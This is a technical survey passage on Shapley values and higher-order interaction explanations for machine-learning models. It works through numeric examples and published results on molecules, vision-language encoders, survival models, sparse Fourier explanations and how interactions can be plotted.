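| Model | Baseline: feature 1 | Baseline: feature 2 | Baseline: pair | Conditional: feature 1 | Conditional: feature 2 | Conditional: pair |
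|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)² | 12 | 12 | −18 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

The third model needs an explanation of order 2 only because of its outputs when the two features differ. The conditional rule ignores those outputs, so it gives all three models the same explanation. However, that explanation includes an interaction even for 2x₁.

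Which behaviour is preferable depends on the purpose, and Sarpong and Commey summarise the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional rule for almost all uses, because the conditional rule confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management, because the interventional rule can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features. The 12, 12 and −18 in the table are an example. Many papers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The −18 is useful to someone debugging the third model, because it shows that predictions will go wrong if the two features ever stop moving together, but it is a distraction for someone who wants to know what information in a borrower's file drove a prediction.

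The conditional rule is also harder to apply. The required distribution is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, so the analyst has to estimate it for many coalitions. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) does this by finding the training cases with the most similar values for the present features and taking the missing values from them. An error in this estimate can produce an interaction that is in neither the model nor the data.

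A compromise is to intervene but keep only inputs that resemble real data. *RelShap* (2026) describes a version by Taufiq and colleagues in which a second model is used to judge which inputs are realistic, so the explanation may depend on how good that model is. This approach also loses the recovery guarantee, because fixing one feature changes which values of the others count as realistic, and this can shift the average of a term that does not contain the fixed feature. In the extreme case above, only inputs with x₁ = x₂ would remain, so the result would match that of the conditional rule.

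In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a functional ANOVA for dependent features, which also keeps both the data's distribution and the order of the model. It requires each effect to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its features. For x₁ + x₂ with correlated features, the effects are x₁ and x₂, with no interaction. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) uses these effects as the Möbius interactions from which it computes Shapley values. Enouen and Liu consider the method attractive but say it requires so much computation that it is rarely used with more than a small number of features. It also has no unique answer when one feature fully determines another, so in the extreme case it would allow either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂.

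Some evidence suggests that people find the less realistic rules easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several kinds of Shapley values with analysts, who rated a variant that draws each absent feature separately as the clearest. This variant breaks even the correlations among the absent features and produces more impossible inputs than the usual interventional rule. A clear explanation can still mislead, so this finding does not refute the objection.

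An advantage of the interventional rule is that which order is exact depends only on the model. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* describes the interventional decomposition as minimal, a property that the conditional decomposition lacks. The drawback is that some of the interactions may matter only for inputs that will never arise.

### Do more accurate models contain more interaction?

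A model with interactions can represent more functions than one without, so one might expect the most accurate models to contain the most interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this in 2023. They measured a model's average degree of interaction as

degree = average of Σ |S| · |fₛ(xₛ)| / average of Σ |fₛ(xₛ)|

where fₛ(xₛ) is the interventional Möbius interaction of the group S, both sums run over all groups, and the averages are over the cases in the data. This is the typical size of a group, weighted by how strongly the group affects the output. For a single prediction like the two-feature game from the first section, with interactions of 4, 2 and 6, the degree is (4 + 2 + 2 · 6)/12 = 1.5. The four-feature game has a degree of 4.

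They compared four types of classifier: a GAM of order 1, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases. The four datasets had between 4 and 10 features:

| Dataset | Cases | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Folktables Income | 152,149 | whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 |
| Folktables Travel | 133,549 | whether a Californian commutes for more than 20 minutes |
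| German Credit | 1,000 | whether a borrower is a credit risk |
| Iris | 150 | whether a flower belongs to a given species |

The GAMs did fairly well on all four datasets. On the more complex ones, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The degree of interaction varied widely between classifiers, and those with more interaction were not reliably more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. Some interaction seemed necessary for the best accuracy, but several models contained more than they needed.

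The degree measures how poorly a model suits additive explanations, but a model with a high degree can still be easy to understand in other ways. For example, writing a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions as a sum of feature effects requires terms for large groups of features, because whether a training case counts as a neighbour depends on all features together. Yet we can explain any of its predictions by showing the neighbours that produced it.

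The experiment was small and included no neural networks. It also used the interventional rule, so some of the measured interaction could come from unrealistic inputs. Enouen and Liu (2025) instead limited the order of the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. They compared ordinary neural networks with GAMs on three tasks. For the bird photographs, the GAMs' features were image patches, and the higher-order model could combine patches within a 3 × 3 block.

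| Task | Measure | Neural network | GAM of order 1 | Higher-order GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes | error (lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species on a plot of land | accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species (200 classes) | accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family (37 classes) | accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

For the two tabular datasets, a few interactions were enough to match or beat the network. Much of the gain on the bike data came from one pair, the hour and whether it is a working day, since people travel at different times at weekends. In the tree data, altitude and soil interact because the information they carry is partly redundant.

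For the photographs, allowing blocks of 2 × 2 patches raised species accuracy from 33.2% to 45.8%, but allowing 3 × 3 blocks added only one more percentage point. Enouen and Liu suggest that the network relies on interactions between distant patches or among larger numbers of patches, although a better-designed GAM might close part of the gap. Low orders therefore look much safer for tabular data than for images.

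They turn this comparison into a practical test. If a GAM of order 1 can match a model's accuracy on a dataset, one can generally trust Shapley values there, and if it cannot, one should be wary. The test is more reliable when the GAM fails to match. A GAM that matches a network's accuracy shows that the task does not require large interactions, but the network may contain them anyway, as several of the 2023 classifiers did. Training the GAM to reproduce the network's own predictions, which Enouen and Liu also suggest, is a stricter check. But even a perfect match on real data does not guarantee a match on masked inputs. In the extreme case above, x₁ + x₂ reproduces every real prediction of the third model, which still has a pair interaction of −18 at the input (3, 3) under the baseline rule. If the match also held for every masked input, the Shapley values would be exact under the baseline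 and interventional rules, but they might not be under the conditional rule, where even x₁ + x₂ has an interaction whenever its features are correlated.

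## What successive orders show in real predictions

Published examples show what a reader learns from a particular explanation better than an average R² does. In several of them, researchers explained the same prediction at more than one order. Most researchers chose examples to illustrate their own method, so the examples show what a higher order can reveal but not how often it does. Few examples have a known right answer, so usually the only check is whether the explanation agrees with what experts already believe. However, a model can predict correctly for reasons no expert would give.

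### Atoms, bonds and rings

Molecules make good test cases because chemists know which groups of atoms cause many of their properties. In their 2025 paper on graph neural networks, Muschalik and colleagues treat each atom as a feature and replace an absent atom's input values with the average over all atoms in the molecule. Each layer of such a network updates an atom's description with information from the atoms bonded to it, and a final step, the readout, combines the descriptions into a prediction. The method uses this structure to compute interaction values exactly rather than estimating them.

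One network predicts whether a substance causes mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria. It correctly classified a 30-atom molecule containing NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutations. Each group consists of a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Both the k-Shapley values of order 2 and the Möbius interactions attribute most of the evidence to the bonds in these groups, not to the nitrogen atom itself.

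An explanation of order 1 cannot make this distinction. Suppose that each of the two bonds in a group has an interaction of 2 and that the atoms contribute nothing on their own. The nitrogen belongs to both bonds, so its Shapley value is 2, while each oxygen gets 1. A reader would take the nitrogen for the most important atom. The agreement with the Möbius interactions shows that the pair values do not come only from larger interactions, unlike those in the four-feature game.

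An explanation's agreement with chemistry does not prove that it describes the network correctly. The paper describes keeping only 1,768 of the 4,337 molecules, those whose labels match the presence or absence of known toxic groups, although its table of datasets still lists all 4,337. If the groups determine the labels, a network that has learned the task should rely on them. But the networks classified only 73% to 81% of the test molecules correctly, so they had not fully learned that rule.

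Muschalik and colleagues trained one two-layer network with a linear readout and another with a small neural network as its readout. Both performed about equally well, and their low-order explanations were similar, highlighting the NO₂ groups, but their Möbius interactions differed substantially. With a linear readout, atoms can interact only if some atom receives information from all of them. The neural readout removes this limit.

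The case for very high orders comes from a second task, recognising molecules that contain a benzene ring, which consists of six carbon atoms. Muschalik and colleagues expected a well-trained network to use interactions among at least six atoms. In a molecule of 21 atoms, the largest positive Möbius interaction was indeed that of the six ring atoms. No explanation below order 6 can give the ring its own number. If a ring had an interaction of 6 and nothing else, the lower orders would show:

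| Explanation | Each atom | Each pair of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (order 1) | 1 | – |
| k-Shapley values, order 2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1.14 | 0.86 |

All 15 pairs get the same number, whether the two atoms are neighbours or lie on opposite sides of the ring. A reader could not tell from these numbers that the six atoms act only as a unit.

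A network can do nearly as well without the six-atom interaction. In a two-layer network, information travels at most two bonds, so no atom in a simple six-atom ring receives information from the whole ring. If the readout is linear, the interaction among all six atoms is then zero by the paper's theorem. Yet the two-layer networks classified 85.1% to 90.5% of the molecules correctly, compared with 85.7% to 90.8% for three-layer networks. The six-atom interaction matches the textbook definition of benzene, but an explanation without it could be just as true for another network that gives mostly the same answers.

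Pyridine is a benzene ring with one carbon replaced by nitrogen, and the network correctly classified it as not benzene. The Shapley values highlight the nitrogen. In the Shapley–Taylor explanation of order 2, the nitrogen's individual value is zero, but its pairs with the neighbouring carbons have nonzero values. Pairs among the five carbons count against benzene, most strongly for carbons opposite each other. Muschalik and colleagues suspect that larger interactions lie behind the nitrogen's pairs, since Shapley–Taylor distributes all larger interactions over the pairs. The order-2 explanation thus corrects the impression that the nitrogen acts alone, but doesn't identify the atoms it acts with. The explained molecule has only six atoms, so its 63 Möbius interactions would show which atoms these are.

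The rule for absent atoms also gives the nitrogen more weight. If an atom's features encode only its element, an absent atom in pyridine is represented as five-sixths carbon and one-sixth nitrogen, so removing a carbon changes the input much less than removing the nitrogen. In a molecule of identical atoms, removing atoms would change nothing, and every interaction would be zero. The explanation also depends on the type of network, since three types that all classified pyridine correctly gave different explanations.

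Sometimes a higher order adds little. Muschalik and colleagues also explained a network that predicts how far chlorine has spread through Hanoi's water pipes, modelled as 32 connected points. The order-2 explanation consisted mostly of effects of single points, which spread from the reservoir in the direction of the flow, so Shapley values would have given much the same picture.

### Word pairs, and words with images

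The earliest examples come from text. In 2020, Dhamdhere and colleagues used the Shapley–Taylor index to find negations in a sentiment model, and pairs that linked a question to its passage in a question-answering model. In 2022, Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a model that judges film reviews. In one review, "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but the pair had a value of +0.818. Shapley values would hide this double negative, as they do with "never fails" in the first section.

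These pairs are persuasive because anyone who knows English can see that they make sense. That also makes it easy to list only the sensible pairs and leave out the rest.

More recent work on models that match images with captions includes a test with a designed answer. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, study CLIP and SigLIP-2, which return a score for how well a caption fits an image. The features are the words of the caption and the patches of the image. For the test, they combined four pictures into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. Each object's word should interact positively with the patches of its own picture and negatively with the others. The score is the share of the total interaction, ignoring signs when adding it up, that meets this expectation, and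 random numbers score 0.25. For CLIP, the averages over 500 inputs were:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Shapley interactions, order 2 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP (pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The Shapley values get worse with every added object, while the order-2 explanations do not. This is partly built into the test, because a single number for a patch can show how important the patch is but not which word it belongs to. The result confirms that order 1 lacks this information and that the information at order 2 is mostly what one would expect, but it does not measure how often users need that information. XCLIP, which does not use Shapley values, scores highest with several objects because it covers only pairs of a word and a patch. It did badly when Baniecki and colleagues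 used explanations to choose which words and patches to remove, a task that also requires the effects of single features and of pairs within the image or the caption.

The designed answer is only an assumption about what the model does. With the paper's own method, SigLIP-2 scored 0.89 to 0.90 and CLIP 0.81 to 0.85 for models of the same size. The scores alone don't show whether SigLIP-2 is better at telling the objects apart or pairwise interactions describe it better.

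One error shows more clearly what pairs can add. For one caption, the strongest interaction linked the word fragment "doll" to an image patch showing the word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues comment that the model was arguably right for the wrong reasons. Shapley values could have marked both the fragment and the patch as important, and a reader might have assumed that the patch showed a doll. This example used weighted Banzhaf interactions, which do not have to sum to the prediction, but a Shapley interaction index of order 2 also gives each pair a value, so it could reveal the same kind of error.

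Such worked examples are harder to find for current language models. Thies and colleagues include language models in their comparison of estimators but do not interpret the models' individual predictions. They do show an order-2 explanation of SigLIP-2, estimated from a sample of model outputs. Ma and colleagues still provide the better evidence for language models. In 2026 they measured an improvement from single features to pairs, which shows that pairs help predict the models' behaviour but not whether a person could make sense of the pairs.

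### Interactions that depend on what the game measures

Even when the values are exact, a reader can mistake a property of the game for a property of the model. This is easy to see in survival models, which predict how likely a patient is to be alive at each point in time. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* extends k-Shapley values to these models, with a separate explanation for each time point.

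The same model has several outputs to explain. The hazard is the risk of dying at a given moment for someone still alive. The probability of surviving to a given time follows from the hazard up to that time. Many models add up the features' effects on the logarithm of the hazard, so their effects on the hazard itself multiply. The paper proves that even when such a model has no interactions in the log-hazard, it has interactions in the hazard and in the survival probability.

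Suppose that each of two favourable features halves the hazard, regardless of the other. The pair's Möbius interaction then depends on the output:

| Output | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-hazard (base 2) | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Hazard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Survival, when 50% survive with neither | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.841 | −0.073 |
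| Survival, when 10% survive with neither | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.562 | +0.030 |

The last two rows could describe the same patient at an earlier and a later time. The interaction changes sign between them, although the two features never interact in the log-hazard.

The paper tested its method on ten simulated formulas with three features, for which the right answer is known. For a formula with no interactions in the log-hazard, the order-2 explanations of the hazard and the survival probability still contained nonzero interactions between pairs of features, as the theory predicts. In another formula, feature 1 appeared in a term of its own that did not change with time t, and in the term 0.2 · x₁ · x₃² · log(t + 1), whose effect grows with t. The explanation of the log-hazard nevertheless gave feature 1 an individual effect that changed with time.

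This follows from the treatment of absent features. When feature 3 is absent, x₃² averages 1, so feature 1 alone gets 0.2 · x₁ · log(t + 1), and the pair gets the rest. In the explained case, x₁ = −1.265 and x₃ = −0.644. The term equals −0.105 · log(t + 1), but the explanation splits it into −0.253 · log(t + 1) for feature 1 and +0.148 · log(t + 1) for the pair. The pair's value has the opposite sign to the term itself. As with x₁x₂ in the previous section, the formula and the explanation are both correct ways to write the same function.

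These results affect how to interpret the paper's medical examples. One model predicts survival with uveal melanoma, an eye cancer, from nine features. At order 1, age, tumour diameter and the rate of cell division were among the most important. At order 2, a small diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The paper suggests that the model treats them as redundant. That may be true, but the table shows that two independent favourable features also have a negative interaction when more than about 15% of patients survive without them. Explaining the log-hazard could help decide between these readings.

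Order 2 did make single-feature effects more consistent among patients with similar values of a feature. Their Shapley values for that feature had been quite different because they included shares of its interactions, and order 2 separates out the pairwise interactions. A doctor who wants to know what tumour diameter contributes across patients would find these effects easier to use than the Shapley values.

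The second medical example combines microscope images with clinical records of breast cancer patients. For one patient at 4.24 years, the order-2 explanation showed a strong interaction between having no cancer in the lymph nodes and having had a lumpectomy, surgery that removes only part of the breast. The paper interprets this as a sign of a favourable prognosis. The paper found interactions among image patches and among clinical features, but none between the two types. For the same model and patient, the pattern among the patches changed when the paper explained the probability of death at 4.24 years instead of survival up to then.

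Interactions can also come from causal links between features. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, a coalition's value is the expected outcome after setting its features to their observed values and letting all other features respond. Suppose setting feature 1 raises the outcome by 2, setting feature 2 raises it by 3, and setting both also raises it by 3, because feature 1 affects the outcome only through feature 2. The Shapley values are 1 and 2, which don't reveal this causal chain. At order 2, the features get 2 and 3 and the pair gets −2, because fixing feature 2 removes the whole effect of feature 1.

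The paper shows such explanations for four datasets with five to eight features, from order 1 up to the Möbius interactions. According to the paper, each increase in order gives a more detailed view of the causal structure, but the growing number of terms makes the explanation harder to interpret. The paper plots the interactions without testing whether they are right. An algorithm learned the causal graphs from the data, so a higher order describes the learned graph in more detail, including its mistakes. For Brazilian houses, the graph treats rent and property tax as causes of floor area, although the reverse seems more likely. For laptop prices, most features have names such as "N_0", so readers cannot check the result against what they know about laptops.

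With hyperparameters, the game depends even more directly on the analyst's question. *HyperSHAP* defines five games, which cover particular configurations, whole ranges of settings, and the bias of the program that searches for good settings. Earlier studies sometimes found only weak interactions between hyperparameters, and weak interactions could allow simpler tuning.

In a small version of the paper's main game, suppose tuning the learning rate alone raises the best accuracy from 80% to 86%, tuning the batch size alone raises it to 84%, and tuning both raises it to 87%. The Shapley values are 4.5 points for the learning rate and 2.5 for the batch size. At order 2, the settings get 6 and 4 points, and the pair gets −3 because tuning either setting adds 3 points less once the other has been tuned. Someone with time to tune only one setting can gain 6 of the 7 points by tuning the learning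 rate, more than its Shapley value of 4.5 suggests.

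## What complexity means for the reader: order, number of terms and sparsity

Each increase in order gives the reader more numbers to interpret:

| Features | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 385 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 6,195 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | 4,087,975 | about 10³⁰ |

Often, most of these numbers are nonzero. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) computed the k-Shapley value of every group of the ten features in one bike-rental prediction, and 751 of the values were nonzero.

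### A short rule can need a long list

The order of an explanation limits its length but does not measure how complicated the model is. The four-feature game has one nonzero Möbius interaction but ten nonzero k-Shapley values at k = 2, so the complete Möbius description is much shorter than the order-2 summary.

Conversely, a model can be simple enough to describe in one sentence and still have the longest possible list of Möbius interactions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of four features is present and 0 otherwise (a logical OR). Each single feature has a Möbius interaction of 1. Each pair has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is there. Each triple has +1 and the full set has −1. All 15 interactions are nonzero and equal in magnitude, and they sum to 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1.

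Yet the two games are equally hard to approximate at any given order. The four-feature game takes a different value only when all features are present, and the OR model only when all are absent, so the games are mirror images. Swapping presence and absence turns a sum of terms of order k into another sum of terms of order k, and the Shapley weights are the same for coalitions of t and n − t features. Faith-Shap therefore has the same R² for both games at every order.

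The number of terms differs because every Möbius interaction is an AND term, which contributes only if all of its features are present. Other building blocks give other counts. An OR term contributes if any of its features is present. A parity term, also called a Fourier term, changes sign each time one of its features is added or removed. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list formulas for converting between the three. For rules on four features, the number of terms needed, leaving out the constant, is:

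| Rule | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four features are present | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| At least one is present | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| An odd number are present | 15 | 15 | 1 |

A claim that a model is "sparse", meaning that a few terms describe it, therefore needs to name the kind of term.

### Keeping only the largest interactions

If most interactions are close to zero, an explanation could keep only the few strongest, however many features each involves, instead of fixing the order. Kang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on three models with about 20 features each, for breast cancer diagnosis, film reviews and multiple-choice questions. A few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius interactions brought R² close to 1. With the same number of terms as Shapley values, the sparse explanations were up to twice as faithful. But a complete order-3 explanation has only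 1,350 terms, so the result mainly makes it easier to compute the interactions.

Their method for finding the interactions also ran into trouble. According to *SPEX*, a 2025 paper by largely the same team, it fails in practice because Möbius interactions amplify noise. The interaction of a group of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 model outputs. If each output has an independent error of typical size e, the errors combine to about 32e. A Fourier coefficient is an average over outputs, so the errors mostly cancel:

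F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · ν(T), summed over all coalitions T

The Fourier coefficient of a feature set S is (−1/2)^|S| times the discrete derivative with respect to S, averaged with equal weight over all coalitions of the other features. When all coalitions count equally, each Fourier term adds a fixed amount to R², regardless of which other terms are included. Keeping the terms with the largest coefficients in absolute value therefore gives the best fit for that number of Fourier terms.

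The method in *SPEX* finds large Fourier coefficients without listing all groups. The paper tested it on film reviews with words as features, on DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs, also with words as features, and on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several articles, with sentences as features. Faithfulness is the average R² on 10,000 random subsets of each input. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that give one number per feature (LIME and Banzhaf values), and with Faith-Banzhaf at order 2 where the paper could compute it:

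| Input | Terms kept by SPEX | R², SPEX | R², one number per feature | R², Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

Sparse explanations save the most terms on long inputs. For the longest reviews, SPEX kept fewer terms than there are words and still fitted better than a method that gives every word a number. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, a complete order-2 explanation has between 528 and 2,016 terms, and SPEX fitted slightly better with 150. For the shortest reviews, a complete order-2 explanation has at most 120 terms and an R² of 0.96, and SPEX used about three times as many terms to gain the last 0.04.

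Shapley values perform very poorly in this comparison, with an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. *SPEX* points out that they are meant to sum to the full output, not to fit random subsets. A random subset of a 1,000-word review almost always contains between 450 and 550 words, so this R² measures how well an explanation describes the model's output on reviews with about half their words removed.

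A fixed order can miss interactions among larger groups of words. One of the paper's examples changes the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which makes pulling the lever pointless. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 language model, still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". According to the paper, this suggests that the model had overlearned the original puzzle. An explanation of order 3 would have had to spread this four-word interaction over smaller groups.

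The paper partly checked a similar explanation for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. In that explanation, many words in the puzzle's last sentence counted against the correct answer. The sentence warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, which is a further reason not to pull it, yet deleting it raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than its plausibility, but deleting a whole sentence does not confirm the individual interactions.

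Butler and colleagues matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model outputs. On four datasets, their explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those from LASSO, a regression that gives each feature at most one number. About 200 Fourier terms were enough for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions. Thies and colleagues have since estimated interactions more accurately, but the number of terms a reader would have to read is still a separate problem.

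The faster method relies on a hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found among the large interactions. For each large Fourier term, they checked whether the groups with one feature fewer were also among the largest terms. On average, more than 80% were. A hierarchy could make a long list easier to read, since a triple would usually appear with its pairs. But some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier terms themselves. In the four-feature game, all 16 Fourier coefficients have magnitude 0.75, so the hierarchy is perfect, even though only the full set has a Möbius interaction.

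Fourier terms are also hard to put into words. An AND term can be described as "these four words together push the model towards the wrong answer". The equivalent for a Fourier term would be "the output is higher when an even number of these four words is present". Researchers can convert Fourier terms into AND terms, which are easier to follow, but a single Fourier term on five features becomes 31 AND terms, one for each non-empty subgroup. A list of 200 Fourier terms may therefore become much longer when converted. Butler and colleagues accept that interactions are "more difficult to parse than marginal alternatives", meaning explanations with one number per feature.

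### Sparse AND and OR terms as a theory of what networks learn

Quanshi Zhang's team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the stronger claim that a short list of interactions shows the patterns a network has actually learned. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) found that only about 20 to 80 interactions per input had a considerable effect. The paper conceded that no theory guaranteed that a group of input variables with a large effect represents a meaningful concept.

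The group's later work adds OR terms, which shortens the description of models like the four-feature OR. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) analysed image classifiers, a network for 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used nine or ten words, image patches or shape regions as features. Ten features give about 2,000 possible AND and OR terms, of which 10 to 79 mattered on average, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs for all subsets with an R² of 0.997. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) likewise counts about 50 terms per input.

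Although 100 of 2,000 terms is a small fraction, the list is about as long as a low-order explanation. With ten features, a complete explanation has 55 terms at order 2 and 175 at order 3. The list describes only the ten chosen words of a prompt.

Many of the same interactions recur across inputs, which suggests that these terms are more than a convenient summary. In a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, a fixed set of 100 interactions between parts of the face covered 83.0% of the large interactions in individual photographs. For a network that recognises motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. We would expect less repetition if the terms were artefacts of the calculation. However, each case had only nine features, so some overlap is unsurprising.

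The group's method for extracting the terms leaves room for doubt. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes splitting each output into a part for AND terms and a part for OR terms, and choosing the split that minimises the sum of the interactions' absolute values. Many other splits reproduce the same outputs, so the search itself favours sparse descriptions. The paper also warns that a little noise in the output can change the interactions considerably, especially those among large groups of inputs, which agrees with the objection to Möbius interactions in *SPEX*.

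The research group has also tried to prove that sparsity must appear. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) presents a proof for AND terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) lists three conditions that are sufficient for sparsity: the network has no interactions among extremely large groups of features, its average confidence never falls as more features become present, and its confidence stays fairly stable when some features are absent. The first condition assumes part of the result to be proved. It also excludes an OR over all the features, which has an AND interaction for every group of features.

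Zhang and colleagues instead require the average output to rise smoothly as features are added. For AND terms, this helps because a group of j features lies inside a random coalition of t features with probability C(t, j)/C(n, j), so the average outputs for all values of t determine the sum of the interactions of each size. Only a few interactions can be large if that sum is small and there is little cancellation between positive and negative interactions. But the researchers measured the amount of cancellation in real models and did not derive it, so the argument does not rule out a network with many large interactions of opposite signs.

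They also tested which terms carry over to new data. For each network, they trained a second one with the same architecture on the test data and checked which of the first network's large interactions were also large in the second. More than 70% of the total effect of single features carried over, but only 32.75% of the effect of groups of six. The interactions that a low-order explanation omits are therefore often patterns that do not generalise. Someone auditing a model needs to know about these patterns, because they affect its predictions and are the most likely to fail on new cases.

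### What a fixed order guarantees

An explanation that drops the fixed order also loses interaction efficiency. Suppose a prediction is 10 above the output with no features, made up of five interactions of 1 and 500 of 0.01. The five largest interactions account for only half of this difference, even though each omitted one is tiny. With a fixed order, an index redistributes what it leaves out among the terms it keeps, so the total stays correct. A sparse explanation can restore the total by adding one number for "everything else", but the reader does not know which features that number belongs to.

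Another solution is to compute a Shapley interaction index from the sparse approximation, using the conversion formulas of Butler and colleagues. The index values then sum to the approximation's output for the full input, which may differ from the model's output.

Selecting the largest interactions also breaks linearity. Suppose model A has an interaction of 5 for group P and 4 for group R, and model B has 5 for group Q and 4 for R. In the average of the two models, P and Q have 2.5 each and R has 4, so R is the largest interaction even though it is not the largest in either model. Symmetry can also fail. In the OR model, all 15 Möbius interactions have the same absolute value, so any shorter list must arbitrarily leave out groups that are interchangeable with groups it keeps.

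A fixed order also gives every prediction the same list of groups, so predictions are easy to compare. In sparse explanations, a group that appears for one borrower may be absent for the next because its interaction is zero, because it fell just below the cut-off, or because the search missed it.

Xu and colleagues found a way to keep both a short list and the correct total. They divide the features into groups that do not overlap, and give each group its Shapley value in a game where the groups are the players. The explanation then has at most n numbers, which sum to the prediction. To choose the groups, they minimise

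[ν(N) − Σ ν(S)]² + λ · (number of pairs of features that share a group)

where the sum runs over the groups S, ν(∅) is 0, and λ sets the penalty for large groups. With a small λ, the four-feature game becomes one group with a value of 12, which is exactly right. The OR model also becomes a single group, with a value of 1. To distinguish such cases, the method also reports the group's output minus the sum of its members' outputs when each is present alone. This is 12 − 0 = 12 for the four-feature game and 1 − 4 = −3 for the OR model.

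In the ordinary Shapley values for the bike-rental prediction, winter counted towards high demand and a medium temperature counted against it. The new method's explanation is far easier to read than 751 numbers. It grouped season, humidity and temperature, which describe a day that was dry and fairly warm for winter, and it grouped the day of the week with the wind speed, which describe a Saturday with little wind.

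The drawback is that each feature can belong to only one group. If feature 2 interacts separately with features 1 and 3, the method must either merge all three or leave out an interaction. The method's first step tests whether the average discrete derivative of each pair differs from zero. In the three-feature majority game, the derivatives of 1 and −1 cancel, so the test would find no interaction if it sampled both contexts equally often.

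### Bars, networks and hypergraphs

A good plot can help readers take in more numbers. Bordt and von Luxburg draw one bar per feature and split each interaction equally among the features involved, with positive shares above the axis and negative shares below. At every order, the bar's height above the axis minus its depth below equals the feature's Shapley value.

For the OR model at k = 4, each bar contains +1 for the feature itself, −1.5 from its three pairs, +1 from its three triples and −0.25 from the full set. The segments add up to 0.25, but their combined length is 3.75. The plot shows that interactions matter but not which features interact. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in their bike-rental example, where temperature had equally strong positive and negative interactions and it was hard to tell which were important.

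Network plots show which features interact. The software of Muschalik and colleagues draws features as points and pairs as lines between them. This works well for ten features, which have 45 pairs, but 100 features have 4,950 pairs. A line joins only two points, so triples and larger groups require a hypergraph, in which one connection can join any number of points. When the features are atoms, the molecule's structure provides a natural layout for the points. Features such as age, income and debts have no such layout, and overlapping groups soon become hard to separate.

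Plots also encourage readers to treat every number as an effect. In the shapiq documentation's example of California house prices, latitude has a clearly positive Shapley value for a house near San Francisco. At order 2, nearly all of this value moves to the pair of latitude and longitude. The documentation concludes that people can read Shapley interactions the way they already read Shapley values. This is too optimistic for k-Shapley values and Faith-Shap, because plots draw their balancing terms the same way as real effects.

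### Whether people understand interactions

The 2021 survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* noted that interactions among several features are often hard to visualise and understand, and called for better user studies. The closest evidence comes from other displays of interactions and gives little reason to assume that readers will understand higher-order interactions without help.

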